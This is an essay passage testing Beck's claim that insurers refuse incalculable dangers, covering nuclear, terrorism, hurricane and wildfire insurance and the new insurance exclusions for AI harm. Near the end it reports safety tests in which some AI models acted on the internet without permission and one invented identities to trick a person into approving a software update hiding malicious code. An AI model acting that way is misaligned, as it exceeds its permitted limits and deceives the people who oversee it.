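The limit rose again, to $500 million, in January 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023). That is still less than the $60 million of 1957 after inflation, despite decades without a loss that exhausted a policy. A few members left the liability pool after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the policies cover terrorism at nuclear plants, and one left after Fukushima, but the pool raised its limit after both events. The number of companies in the pool fell from 47 in 1998 to 23 in 2019. The remaining members keep about two-thirds of the risk themselves, whereas the earlier members passed more than two-thirds to reinsurers.

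Insurers could probably offer more coverage. In 2019 the pool's members had a combined surplus, meaning assets minus what they owe, of over $300 billion, and they offered $450 million in coverage per site. The surplus also has to support all their other policies, but the limit is low partly by choice and partly because capital is short.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Claims from the worst American nuclear power accident stayed well within the insurance limit. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The insurance pools advanced living expenses to families who had left, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action for economic losses. Altogether they paid about $71 million, including legal costs, of the $140 million available. Cleaning up the plant took about twelve years and cost some $973 million, which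 liability insurance did not cover. The NRC has since required operators to carry separate insurance for their own sites.

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three reactors at Fukushima released radioactive material at once. The Congressional Research Service reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, while Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage at more than $200 billion, apparently including the cleanup. Japanese law required operators to have about $1.1 billion available for claims and did not limit their liability beyond that. But the company could not pay everything it was liable for, and the Japanese government had to step in.

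The United States now has more money available for a nuclear accident than any other country, and nearly all of it would come from the owners of reactors. Insurers pay the first $500 million. Above that, every owner of a large reactor must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5 per cent, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress added the owners' contributions in 1975, and by November 1982 there were enough reactors for the government to drop its own guarantee for the large ones. It still guarantees reactors of less than 100 megawatts, whose operators need at most $74 million of insurance, and pays for damage above that up to $560 million.

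Other countries have much less set aside. Around 2020, operators in France, which had 56 reactors running, had less than $800 million available for an accident, and operators in China had $48 million.

Reitze and Rowe (1987) objected that deferred premiums create only an illusion of coverage, since owners do not pay until after the accident. The scheme also limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. And it pools the risk among companies that might all be in trouble at the same time. Japan closed all its reactors in the year or so after Fukushima. If American regulators did the same, companies would owe the premiums just as they lost the revenue from their reactors.

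In other respects Price-Anderson resembles the French accident law of 1898. After a severe release, operators must waive most of their legal defences, so victims need to prove that the radiation harmed them but not that anyone was at fault. In exchange, the operators' liability is capped. But the French worker knew the rate of compensation in advance, whereas if the damage from a nuclear accident exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide how much more to pay and where to find the money. Homeowners cannot insure themselves separately, because all American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

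If an accident like Fukushima, with three reactors at one site, happened in the United States, liability would be limited to about $47.8 billion, roughly half of the damages to the public in Japan. Private insurers' $500 million would cover about half of one per cent of damages on the Japanese scale. Supporters of the Act say that it guarantees victims money faster than ordinary lawsuits would, at little cost to the taxpayer. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Both can be right, because the government has paid nothing for large reactors since 1982, but the public still bears any damages above the limit.

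Beck's criterion therefore works better as a matter of degree than as a line between insurable and uninsurable dangers. Insurers accepted nuclear power but limited their coverage so tightly that we can infer little from it about a disaster. Their caution shows that private insurers will not stake much money on the engineers' probabilities, and Beck was right that the public should know this. It does not show, as he supposed it did, that those probabilities are wrong.

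The subsidy may still be modest. If an accident causing $90 billion of damage happened once every two hundred years, the cost above the $16.3 billion limit would average about $370 million a year, or less than $4 million per reactor. Most core-damage accidents would probably cost far less, as Three Mile Island did. But the calculation assumes the engineers' estimate is right. If serious accidents are ten times as likely as they think, the subsidy is ten times as large, and the top layer has no market price to check their estimate against.

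## Have insurers really refused the largest modern dangers?

Nuclear power suits Beck's argument unusually well, because insurers limited their cover from the start and have never had to pay a very large claim. Terrorism is a harder test, because American insurers routinely covered it, lost about $40 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then had to decide whether to continue. *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, by the sociologists Ericson and Doyle (2004), examines what the industry and the federal government did next. Their book *Uncertain business*, published the same year, reports their ethnographic research (close study of people at work) on life, disability, earthquake and terrorism insurance.

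### Terrorism before and after 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even though terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. They had insured the danger without calculating it. The policies excluded war, and President Bush had called the attacks a new kind of war, but the industry agreed to pay. Nearly 150 insurers and reinsurers shared the cost, according to the economists Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan in the magazine Regulation (2005).

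Reinsurers, which had taken on part of insurers' risk, then stopped covering terrorism. The head of The Hartford, a large American insurer, complained in PBS's *Insuring Terror* that his company still had to write policies covering every kind of catastrophe. In October 2001 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the industry, asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism.

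These events fit Beck's theory, but the refusal did not last. Bougen (2009), in *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society*, a study of six years of congressional debate on terrorism insurance, quotes the aviation director of the New Orleans airport. Until the end of September, the airport had paid $321,000 a year for $300 million of cover against essentially all risks. After September 20, it could get only a policy that excluded war and terrorism. A little later, one company offered $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, and another offered the same for just over $300,000. In late October, the week of the hearing, the airport was offered another $100 million for $573,000. Together with the cheaper $50 million policy, this would give it half its old cover, for war and terrorism alone, at nearly three times its old premium. The terms were bad, but insurers offered them without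 federal support.

Ericson and Doyle concluded that the insurance system had compensated the losses reasonably well, and that insurers, with government as "the ultimate risk manager", had found imaginative ways to keep selling terrorism cover in many settings. They thought this contradicted much of what Beck had written about catastrophes. But they also found the system fragile. Insurers acted on their impressions of an uncertain danger, which could bring them windfall profits or ruin, and this created shortages that left some customers without cover.

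By August 2003, prices had fallen. In the Los Angeles Times article *Insurers Gauge Risks of Terrorism*, executives said actuaries could now estimate the damage from attacks much as they did for hurricanes. Engineers can work out what a truck bomb does to an office tower, but it is much harder to estimate how often somebody will try to use one, and a premium depends on both.

The law professor Tom Baker drew a wider conclusion from the sociologists' research. In *Uncertainty > Risk* (2021), he argued that lawyers wrongly think insurers spread risks whose total cost they can predict. Even life insurance, with centuries of mortality data, turned out to be highly uncertain, and insurers regularly took on risks of losses that could exceed the industry's assets. Baker's own evidence came from the trade in old liabilities. In 1996 Lloyd's of London moved all its non-life obligations from before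 1993, the most important of which were claims for asbestos, pollution and other poisons, into a new company, Equitas, which was to pay them off over fifty years or more.

Asbestos is a worse problem for Beck than terrorism. It is the kind of slow, invisible industrial hazard he wrote about, and insurers covered manufacturers for decades before they understood what it would cost. Insurers can accept a danger because they have not noticed it, so their willingness to cover something does not show that anyone can calculate it. The nuclear record had already shown that insurers may refuse large cover for reasons other than doubt about the engineers' figures, so Beck's test can mislead in both directions.

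### What Congress learned

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government shares the cost of a large attack without charging a premium in advance. Under the terms in force since 2020, the government pays nothing unless insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance that the Act covers, and the government then pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. The Treasury could later recover some or all of the government's share through a surcharge on policies. If losses exceed $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their share owe anything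 more.

Lawmakers intended the Act to last three years, while insurers learned to price the danger. They extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and the 2019 extension runs to the end of 2027.

In *Climate change and insurance*, Collier, Elliott and Lehtonen (2021) report that Beck (2009) cited terrorism insurance as a case in which private companies returned only after the state stepped in. The New Orleans offers came thirteen months before the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), so he had the order wrong. But cover in those months was expensive and patchy. Senators heard in June 2002 that owners of "trophy" properties still had difficulty finding it, and that most policies already excluded chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

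At a later hearing, in 2004, the actuary Robert Hunter presented senators with the Insurance Services Office's rates for a $10 million building with $5 million of contents. Hunter had run a federal insurance programme for riot losses in the 1970s and by then worked for a consumer group.

| Location | Annual premium with TRIA | Annual premium if TRIA expired |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Washington, Chicago, San Francisco | $50,000 | $71,500 |
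| Boston, Seattle, Los Angeles, Houston, Philadelphia | $6,200 | $6,526 |
| Rest of the country | $300 | slightly more |

If the premium exactly matched the expected loss, $50,000 a year would mean that an attack destroyed such a building in New York about once every 300 years, and $300 would mean once every 50,000 years elsewhere. Nobody had the data to justify such figures. Hunter admitted that the predictions were imprecise but told senators "it is doable and it is being done". His stronger argument was that private reinsurers are unlikely to compete with a government that charges nothing for reinsurance. The Treasury made a similar case against renewal in 2005.

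Other economists doubted the Act was needed. Gron and Sykes, in *Terrorism and Insurance Markets*, thought federal help would probably come too late to ease the short-term disruption and might displace private solutions. Smetters (2005), in *Insuring Against Terrorism*, questioned whether the private market had failed.

Bougen reports that in October 2001 an insurance industry representative told a committee in written testimony that terrorism was not quantifiable "and therefore not insurable". The committee had stressed that any help would be temporary, and in spoken testimony the representative said that terrorism was "at this stage" not quantifiable. One member told the Treasury secretary he was a little afraid that the industry "might be taking advantage of us". Property owners, builders and state governors joined the insurers in asking for help. Bougen concluded that this lobbying, not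 any inherent uninsurability, decided the matter.

In 2007 the industry changed its argument. One executive told the Senate that the government said the country was at war, and that war by its nature cannot be insured. Six years earlier, insurers had chosen not to use the war exclusion to avoid paying. Congress rejected a Florida representative's proposal for a federal hurricane fund similar to TRIA. She complained that TRIA's supporters would call her fund a bailout while defending their own.

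This weakens Beck's reason for trusting insurers' refusals. When the government may offer free reinsurance, a company can gain by declaring a danger uninsurable, so the declaration is a negotiating move as well as a judgment about risk. Bougen does not claim that insurers were lying in 2001, and he thinks the change between the written and spoken testimony might reflect real ignorance.

### Simulated hurricanes

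Insurers now price rare disasters with catastrophe models, programs that simulate thousands of events that have not happened. The anthropologist Stephen Collier calls this way of knowing "enactment". *Enacting catastrophe* (Collier, 2008) traces it to American civil defence planners of the late 1940s, who had to estimate the results of a nuclear attack without any series of past attacks to count. Modellers of natural hazards developed similar methods in the 1960s and 1970s, and terrorism specialists later adopted them. Nuclear war was one of Beck's examples of an uncontrollable danger, and planning for it helped produce the technique that insurers now use to price other catastrophes.

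The geographer Leigh Johnson studied how reinsurers use these models for Atlantic hurricanes. In *Insuring climate change?* (2011), she set out to test what she called the "uninsurability hypothesis", a claim she took from Beck that climate change belongs to a new class of dangers that nobody can calculate or insure. She conducted more than forty long interviews with scientists, regulators and people in the industry, attended thirteen conferences, and analysed company and regulatory data.

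A hurricane model has three parts. The first generates thousands of artificial storms, each with a track, wind speeds and rainfall. The second estimates how much damage those winds would do to the kinds of buildings in their path. The third applies the terms of an insurer's contracts to calculate what the insurer would owe. Suppose the program simulates 10,000 years and the insurer loses more than $1 billion in 100 of them. The insurer then treats $1 billion as its one-in-a-hundred-year loss and decides how much capital and reinsurance to hold against it. Insurers widely adopted such models after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when losses far exceeded what underwriters had expected from experience.

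The results depend on how many storms the modellers assume. After the destructive seasons of 2004 and 2005, modelling firms replaced long-run averages with five-year forecasts based on the judgment of expert panels. Insurers used the new results to raise prices and cancel policies along the southern and Gulf coasts, and hundreds of thousands of homeowners ended up with state-run insurers of last resort. Whether a private company would insure these homeowners depended largely on a disputed change in a model's assumptions, made while scientists were still arguing about how far a warming climate had caused the storms.

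Johnson also found that most reinsurers did not allow for climate change in their daily pricing, even though their companies publicly warned about it. They expected to adjust prices and terms at each annual renewal. This practice exposes a weak point in the uninsurability hypothesis. Beck emphasized that nobody can calculate the long-term consequences of such dangers, but a company that sells one-year contracts needs only an adequate estimate for the coming year. The uncertainty about later decades stays with the homeowner, who may have thirty years left on a mortgage.

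Insurers can also pass the worst losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. In a simple version, investors place $100 million in a secure account for three years. If a hurricane of an agreed severity strikes an agreed coast, the insurer gets the money. Otherwise the investors get it back, and they earn more interest than on an ordinary bond. If the estimated chance of such a storm is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is $2 million a year, and investors might ask for $6 million a year for taking the risk.

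Catastrophe bonds address the problem of correlated losses. A storm that hits thousands of an insurer's policies at once is only one small loss for a pension fund, because most of the fund's investments don't depend on the weather in Florida. Investors therefore accept a risk that insurers want to shed. In *Catastrophe risk*, Bougen (2003) saw such arrangements as combining fear that catastrophes were becoming uninsurable with "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity", and questioned whether they would last.

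Terrorism was harder to cover this way. In a paper from TRIA's early years, the modelling firm RMS observed that capital had returned after the 1992 hurricane and the 1994 California earthquake, but that investors were still reluctant after the 2001 attacks and nobody had yet issued an American terrorism bond. One reason is the short historical record of attacks. Another may be that a large enough attack would also bring down share prices, so a pension fund would lose money on the bond and on its shares at the same time.

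Johnson took the growth of the bond market as evidence against the idea that finance was fleeing uninsurable places. Investors sought out particular places, such as Florida, where taking on hurricane risk offered a good return. But she describes this investment as strategic and selective, and wealthy coasts benefit most. In poorer countries, donors and companies promote index insurance, which pays farmers when, for example, rainfall falls below a set level, whatever their actual losses. In the collection that Collier and colleagues introduced, Johnson calls this a second-best option that people accept mainly because they have no other financial protection.

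### Insurance as a tool of government

Collier and colleagues argue that the debate about Beck has paid too much attention to private companies. Governments take part in nearly all catastrophe insurance, as regulators, reinsurers or customers. Dominica, a Caribbean island state, uses insurance to budget in advance for disasters that would otherwise overwhelm its finances. In the United States, the federal government sells most household flood insurance, because private companies largely abandoned it after the Mississippi flood of 1927. When officials in New York City wanted flood maps to reflect climate change, the dispute was about whether homeowners should pay now, through their premiums, for future flooding, and the city ended up with more than one map.

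Wildfire in California is a current example of how such decisions move the limit of private insurance. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new home insurance customers in May 2023 and announced in March 2024 that it would not renew about 72,000 policies. In January 2025, fires in and around Los Angeles destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimated the insured losses at about $40 billion, the same figure as for September 11, though the earlier loss was larger after adjusting for inflation.

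Californians whom no company will insure can buy a basic fire policy from the FAIR Plan, a pool that state law requires property insurers to run. The plan reports that its total exposure rose from $458 billion in September 2024 to about $650 billion in June 2025. The fires left it short of money, and in February 2025 the state's insurance commissioner let it collect $1 billion from its member companies, which could seek to recover half from their customers. Private insurers had thus stopped covering many homes but still carried part of the risk collectively.

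Beck's followers could cite this as evidence that the range of insurable dangers is shrinking, though it is not clear that insurers left because they could not calculate the danger. California requires companies to get the commissioner's approval for their prices, and until the end of 2024 it did not allow them to use catastrophe models to set wildfire premiums or to charge customers for the cost of reinsurance. New rules permit both if companies write more policies in fire-prone areas. If a regulator holds the premium below the expected cost, an insurer will refuse even a danger it can calculate. Some owners could not afford the full price, though, and for them the result would be much the same.

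### What remains of Beck's criterion

By 2009 Beck conceded that private companies do insure catastrophes. He predicted that their cover would be "selective" and "fragile", and that it would expand, collapse and need rescue by governments. This fits the history of terrorism, hurricane and wildfire insurance better than his original claim that insurers refuse the largest dangers because the risks cannot be calculated. But it also abandons that claim, since a market that collapses and recovers does not mark the point where calculation ends.

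Beck could still answer that these markets survive only because the state supports them. That is true of much of American terrorism insurance, particularly in the four most expensive cities. But the argument is too broad as a general defence, because the workplace accident schemes that Beck took as the model of insurable risk also depended on the state. By that standard, industrial accidents would have been uninsurable too.

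The limits on cover give Beck a better argument. The reinsurer Gen Re's article *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* explains that when nobody can estimate the probability of a widespread computer failure, insurers cap their total payout for it so that they can calculate their own exposure. The cap makes the contract insurable but leaves victims with the rest of the loss. The same happens with terrorism at a larger scale. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that the private market was highly unlikely to expand its cover for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks in the foreseeable future. Someone at a hearing that year estimated that a hydrogen bomb on New York would cost trillions of dollars, while cover under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) stops at $100 billion.

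Some people inside the industry agree with Beck about these extremes. According to i-law, a legal information service, the secretary general of the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, wrote after the 2001 attacks that society has to bear the ultimate uninsurable risk. O'Donovan, writing in the British journal *Renewal*, gives the clearest case, insurance against the collapse of markets, which is close to worthless because the companies selling it would probably be unable to pay claims. No model or bond removes this difficulty, because better estimates of the odds would not ensure that anyone was left to pay.

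Most policies, however, including those on cars, have limits, so a cap means little until it is compared with the possible loss. In 2017, a record year, natural and other disasters caused about $337 billion of economic losses, and insurers covered $144 billion, or 43 per cent. For an accident on Fukushima's scale, American private insurers would cover about half of one per cent. Beck's criterion works as a comparison of this kind, and the result can change with a new law, model or disaster. It shows how much of a loss someone has agreed in advance to pay, but not how likely the loss is, which was the question Beck first wanted insurers to settle.

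## Will insurers cover harm from AI?

Most American companies have some insurance against harm from AI without having asked for it. The people who wrote their liability policies weren't thinking about AI, so if a company's chatbot defames somebody, the insurer may have to pay. Insurers also covered terrorism without examining the risk before September 11, 2001, but they have started to withdraw coverage for AI before any loss on that scale.

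### What the new exclusions remove

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three AI exclusions to their liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which sought permission for terrorism exclusions in 2001, drafted them. They apply to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists the coverage each one removes. Insurers use "personal and advertising injury" to mean wrongs such as libel.

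| Form | Harm no longer covered if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and finished work |

Some insurers want broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley, for example, filed wording that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen objects that under such wording a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint.

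State insurance commissioners review these requests. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that they had approved more than 80 per cent of those from subsidiaries of large insurers. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have filed for AI exclusions. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, and the lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that nobody could yet know how broad each insurer's exclusions would be. So far there is much less evidence of what insurers have refused to cover than of what they may refuse.

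Allen also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight standard types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are marked as excluded. That count overstates how far insurers have withdrawn, because each type of insurance covers only its own kind of harm. A company sued over a biased hiring program needs cover under its employment policy, and the table shows that it still has that cover. The table also shows that general liability still covers injuries, though the new forms would remove that cover wherever insurers adopt them.

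Insurers' reasons have little to do with catastrophe. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, from a small base. The losses vary so much that an average is of little use. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025 and concluded that most answers were based on opinion, not data.

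### What companies can buy instead

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has agreed on an error rate with each customer and paid if the system does worse. Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's market, covers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as invented answers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), in San Francisco, offers up to $50 million if the customer passes an audit and then quarterly tests. AXA XL covers only companies that build or run their own models, which leaves out the far larger number that simply use ChatGPT.

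*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the combinations. They promised cover in 53 per cent of these, were ambiguous in 28 per cent and excluded cover in 20 per cent. These figures are more favourable than the Geneva Association's, partly because they include the specialist products. They also rely on marketing material, so the true share of cover is probably lower. In a companion study of 3,054 incidents, the researchers found that insurers' offers bore little relation to what had gone wrong. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, which had caused none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

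The companies that build the largest models need far more than $50 million in cover. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, according to people familiar with its insurance, though one of them thought the figure was much lower. Either amount fell far short of the claims OpenAI already faced.

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm on the scale AI could cause (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also said that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or the expertise to cover a catastrophic incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic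 AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Beck had treated large losses and unknown odds as one problem, but Anthropic listed them separately, as limits on capacity and expertise. They call for different remedies, because more money would increase insurers' capacity but not their expertise.

Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) instead complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal business. The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) objected that a prospectus addresses the wrong people and wanted a second one for the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks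 to investors*, he calculated how much attention the filing gave shareholders.

Anthropic can cover large losses itself. Mowshowitz puts its funds at $131 billion, which makes a $50 million policy trivial, though it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. For a company this rich, insurance matters more as a reason for an outsider to inspect its work than as a source of money.

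### One model, thousands of claims

Kevin Kalinich, who handles technology risks at the insurance broker Aon, says insurers hold back because they could afford one customer's very large loss, but not one mistake by an AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 claims. Thousands of hospitals, banks and law firms now rely on the same few models. If an update makes one of those models give bad medical advice, every hospital that uses it may face lawsuits in the same month.

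Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a limit of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of a full claim this year. If the customers' failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims, or $50 million. If all the customers rely on one model and fail only when it fails, the average payout is the same, but the insurer has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 1 per cent chance of paying $5 billion. Insurers usually make unknown odds bearable by limiting each policy, but those limits don't stop all the claims from arriving together.

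Leung and colleagues argue that this differs from a hurricane, the usual example of correlated losses. A storm comes from outside and has a measurable wind speed, so insurers can model it and write contracts that depend on it, but a faulty AI model has no such scale. They found that the danger fails three of six conditions of insurability: the losses are not independent, the largest possible loss has no clear bound, and no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover it. None of the products they examined covers the combined loss across many insurers' customers. They then asked which condition each possible remedy would ease.

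| Remedy | What it would ease | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers promise to pay customers' copyright claims | Uncertainty about legal costs | Developers will not accept open-ended liability, and losses stay correlated |
| Customers keep a second model ready | Independence | The second model must be a real alternative |
| Companies form a jointly owned insurer | Affordability | Members need similar risks |
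| Insurers form a reinsurance pool | Independence and affordability, across many insurers | It is hard to define who belongs |
| Investors buy catastrophe bonds | The burden of the worst correlated losses | Nobody has agreed on an event that triggers payment |
| Government pays above a threshold | Affordability of the worst losses | Free cover weakens the incentive to take care |

Leung and colleagues expect the remedies to arrive roughly in this order. Developers already make the copyright promises, but Congress is unlikely to act until a disaster forces it to. Catastrophe bonds may be even harder to arrange than the table suggests. As with terrorism, investors could lose money on both the bond and their stocks, because many funds now hold a lot of stock in AI companies, which would probably fall in the same week as the bond.

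### Allen's four proposals

Allen claims in the CSIS paper that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. He cites the example of 2012, when the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers insurance. That worked because nearly every major oil port requires ships to be insured. AI developers face no such requirement, and they have grown enormous with very little insurance. Clinics and small firms that use AI are often asked by customers for proof of insurance, so the exclusions are more likely to slow them than the laboratories that build the most dangerous systems.

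He first proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, run a database of AI incidents. He models it on the system American pilots use to report near misses, which receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Officials remove names from the reports and give those who file them some protection from penalties. Companies would report ordinary AI failures voluntarily on similar terms, but a new law would require them to report severe failures in health care and critical infrastructure.

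Allen's second proposal is for state commissioners to agree on how broad exclusions may be and set a date by which every insurer must state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed such a rule for cyberattacks from 2019. Allen expects his rule to produce some new exclusions, but a company that knows it has no cover can try to buy it.

The third proposal is a federal guarantee for catastrophic AI losses, built in layers like the one for nuclear power. Allen cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and others suggesting about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions, close to the American nuclear figures. If five developers shared a $20 billion layer, each would owe $4 billion, which the richest could easily afford. Allen admits that reactors are easier to insure, since everyone knows where they are and one agency oversees them, while a model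 runs inside millions of business processes. Before the government stepped in, insurers had offered $60 million of nuclear coverage, a record at the time, although Allen writes that they would not cover nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay.

Allen's last proposal is for governments to license independent organizations that check companies' AI systems, so that insurers don't have to rely on what their customers tell them. Connecticut will license up to five from July 2027 in a voluntary trial, and companies that pass will be able to use the result as evidence in court. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has objected that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks once shopped for generous credit ratings. Allen replies that the state would license the checkers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies. This answers only part of the objection, because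 the checkers would still depend on those companies for business. The idea came from the nonprofit Fathom, which also paid for Allen's paper.

Allen thinks insurers' ignorance is the most basic problem and that fixing it would make all the others easier. This is plausible for ordinary claims but doubtful for the failure of a widely used model, because an insurer that knew the exact odds would still face all the claims at once. Of his four proposals, only the federal guarantee addresses that. He says the guarantee would cost nothing if private insurers turn out to cope, as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect. But a free guarantee can change what companies do before anyone claims on it. Private reinsurers, for example, had little reason to compete with the free guarantee for terrorism.

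### Could insurers make developers more careful?

Insurers have sometimes worked to prevent harm as well as pay for it. In 1896, American fire insurers founded the body that still writes the country's model fire codes, and car insurers have long paid for crash tests. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when this happens. Insurance also tempts people to take less care because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout counts insurance as a success only if the insurer's efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

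Under this framework, the analyst first looks for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance. Trout finds several in the AI industry. Developers race for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and one company's safety research also benefits its rivals, so each does too little of it. A developer may also be "judgment-proof", meaning it could cause more damage than it could pay for. The analyst then asks whether insurers would correct these faults, for example by inspecting customers and by charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. The answer depends on the kind of risk, customer and insurer, and on how insurers compete.

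Trout concludes that insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, because customers will not punish the company for those. The best arrangement would be one specialized insurer for the few leading developers, covering only the catastrophes that ordinary policies leave out. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so that each developer would pay for the others' accidents and want to know how the others work. The government would have to require this insurance and forbid "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so put no outsider's money at risk. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

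Cyber insurance is the main evidence against relying on insurers. According to CSIS's summary of a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, and they seldom enforced the requirements they did set. They also arguably financed criminals by paying customers' ransoms. Trout's design avoids some of these problems because a single insurer would have no rivals to undercut. But that insurer would inspect the firms that own it and decide how careful they must be.

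A deeper difficulty is that the possible losses may exceed what developers and insurers can pay. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A compulsory policy of $20 billion would raise the expected loss borne by the developer and its insurer together to $1.2 billion, or 12 per cent of the expected harm. A larger policy would help only up to the limit of the insurer's capital, because the insurer can't pay more than it has either.

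Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from the inspections. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would have good reason to send competent people into a laboratory. But it would have few past accidents to learn from, while fire and car insurers had thousands, so insurers might know least about the risks where insurance could do the most good. Nuclear insurers have inspected reactors and set premiums for them on judgment alone, so AI insurers might manage it too, but a government could also send inspectors without first creating an insurer.

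### When nobody is left to claim

The exclusions mostly concern harms that somebody could pay for. If a company's insurer refuses a libel claim, the victim can still sue the company. After a disaster such as an epidemic that criminals designed with AI's help, the survivors could also sue, but no developer or insurer could pay more than a fraction of the damage. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to seek, award or pay compensation.

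Anthropic's prospectus mentions both copyright claims and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Even an insurer that thought human extinction likely could sell cover against it for a dollar a year and never lose money, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Beck's test fails here because it assumes that insurers sell cover only if they believe the engineers' assurances. Insurers could sell cover against human extinction whatever they believed. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, a colleague put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at more than 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The premium for such cover would not show whether that estimate was right.

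Insurance could reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly. An insurer that has to pay if a model escapes its developer's control and damages a bank would want to see the safeguards against escape, and those might also prevent something worse. But the insurer gains nothing from precautions that only reduce losses above the policy's limit.

Insurers' conduct is good evidence that they cannot yet price lawsuits over AI, and that they fear one model's failure could affect thousands of customers. It is almost no evidence about whether AI could escape human control. Beck distrusted engineers who promised safety, but some AI engineers are themselves warning of this danger. Tests of AI systems provide more direct evidence. In August 2026, according to CSIS, the British government's AI Security Institute published results from 122 safety tests. In ten of them, models from OpenAI and Anthropic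 went onto the internet and did things there that nobody had permitted. One model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that hid malicious code.

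## What changes when the danger is an adversary, not a side effect?

The farmers in Beck's 1986 book damaged their soil while trying to raise their harvests, whereas a terrorist intends the harm. After September 11, 2001, Beck had to decide whether his theory of side effects could also explain people who set out to kill.

### Beck after September 11

In *The cosmopolitan state*, published that December, Beck argued that people's perception of the terrorist threat was a greater danger than the threat itself. He warned that people who see terrorism everywhere become unable to act, and may also give up freedom and democracy in return for security. Terrorists gain from being feared, whereas a pesticide company gains nothing from fear of its products. Beck hoped that alarm over shared dangers would push governments to cooperate, but alarm over terrorism could also help the attackers.

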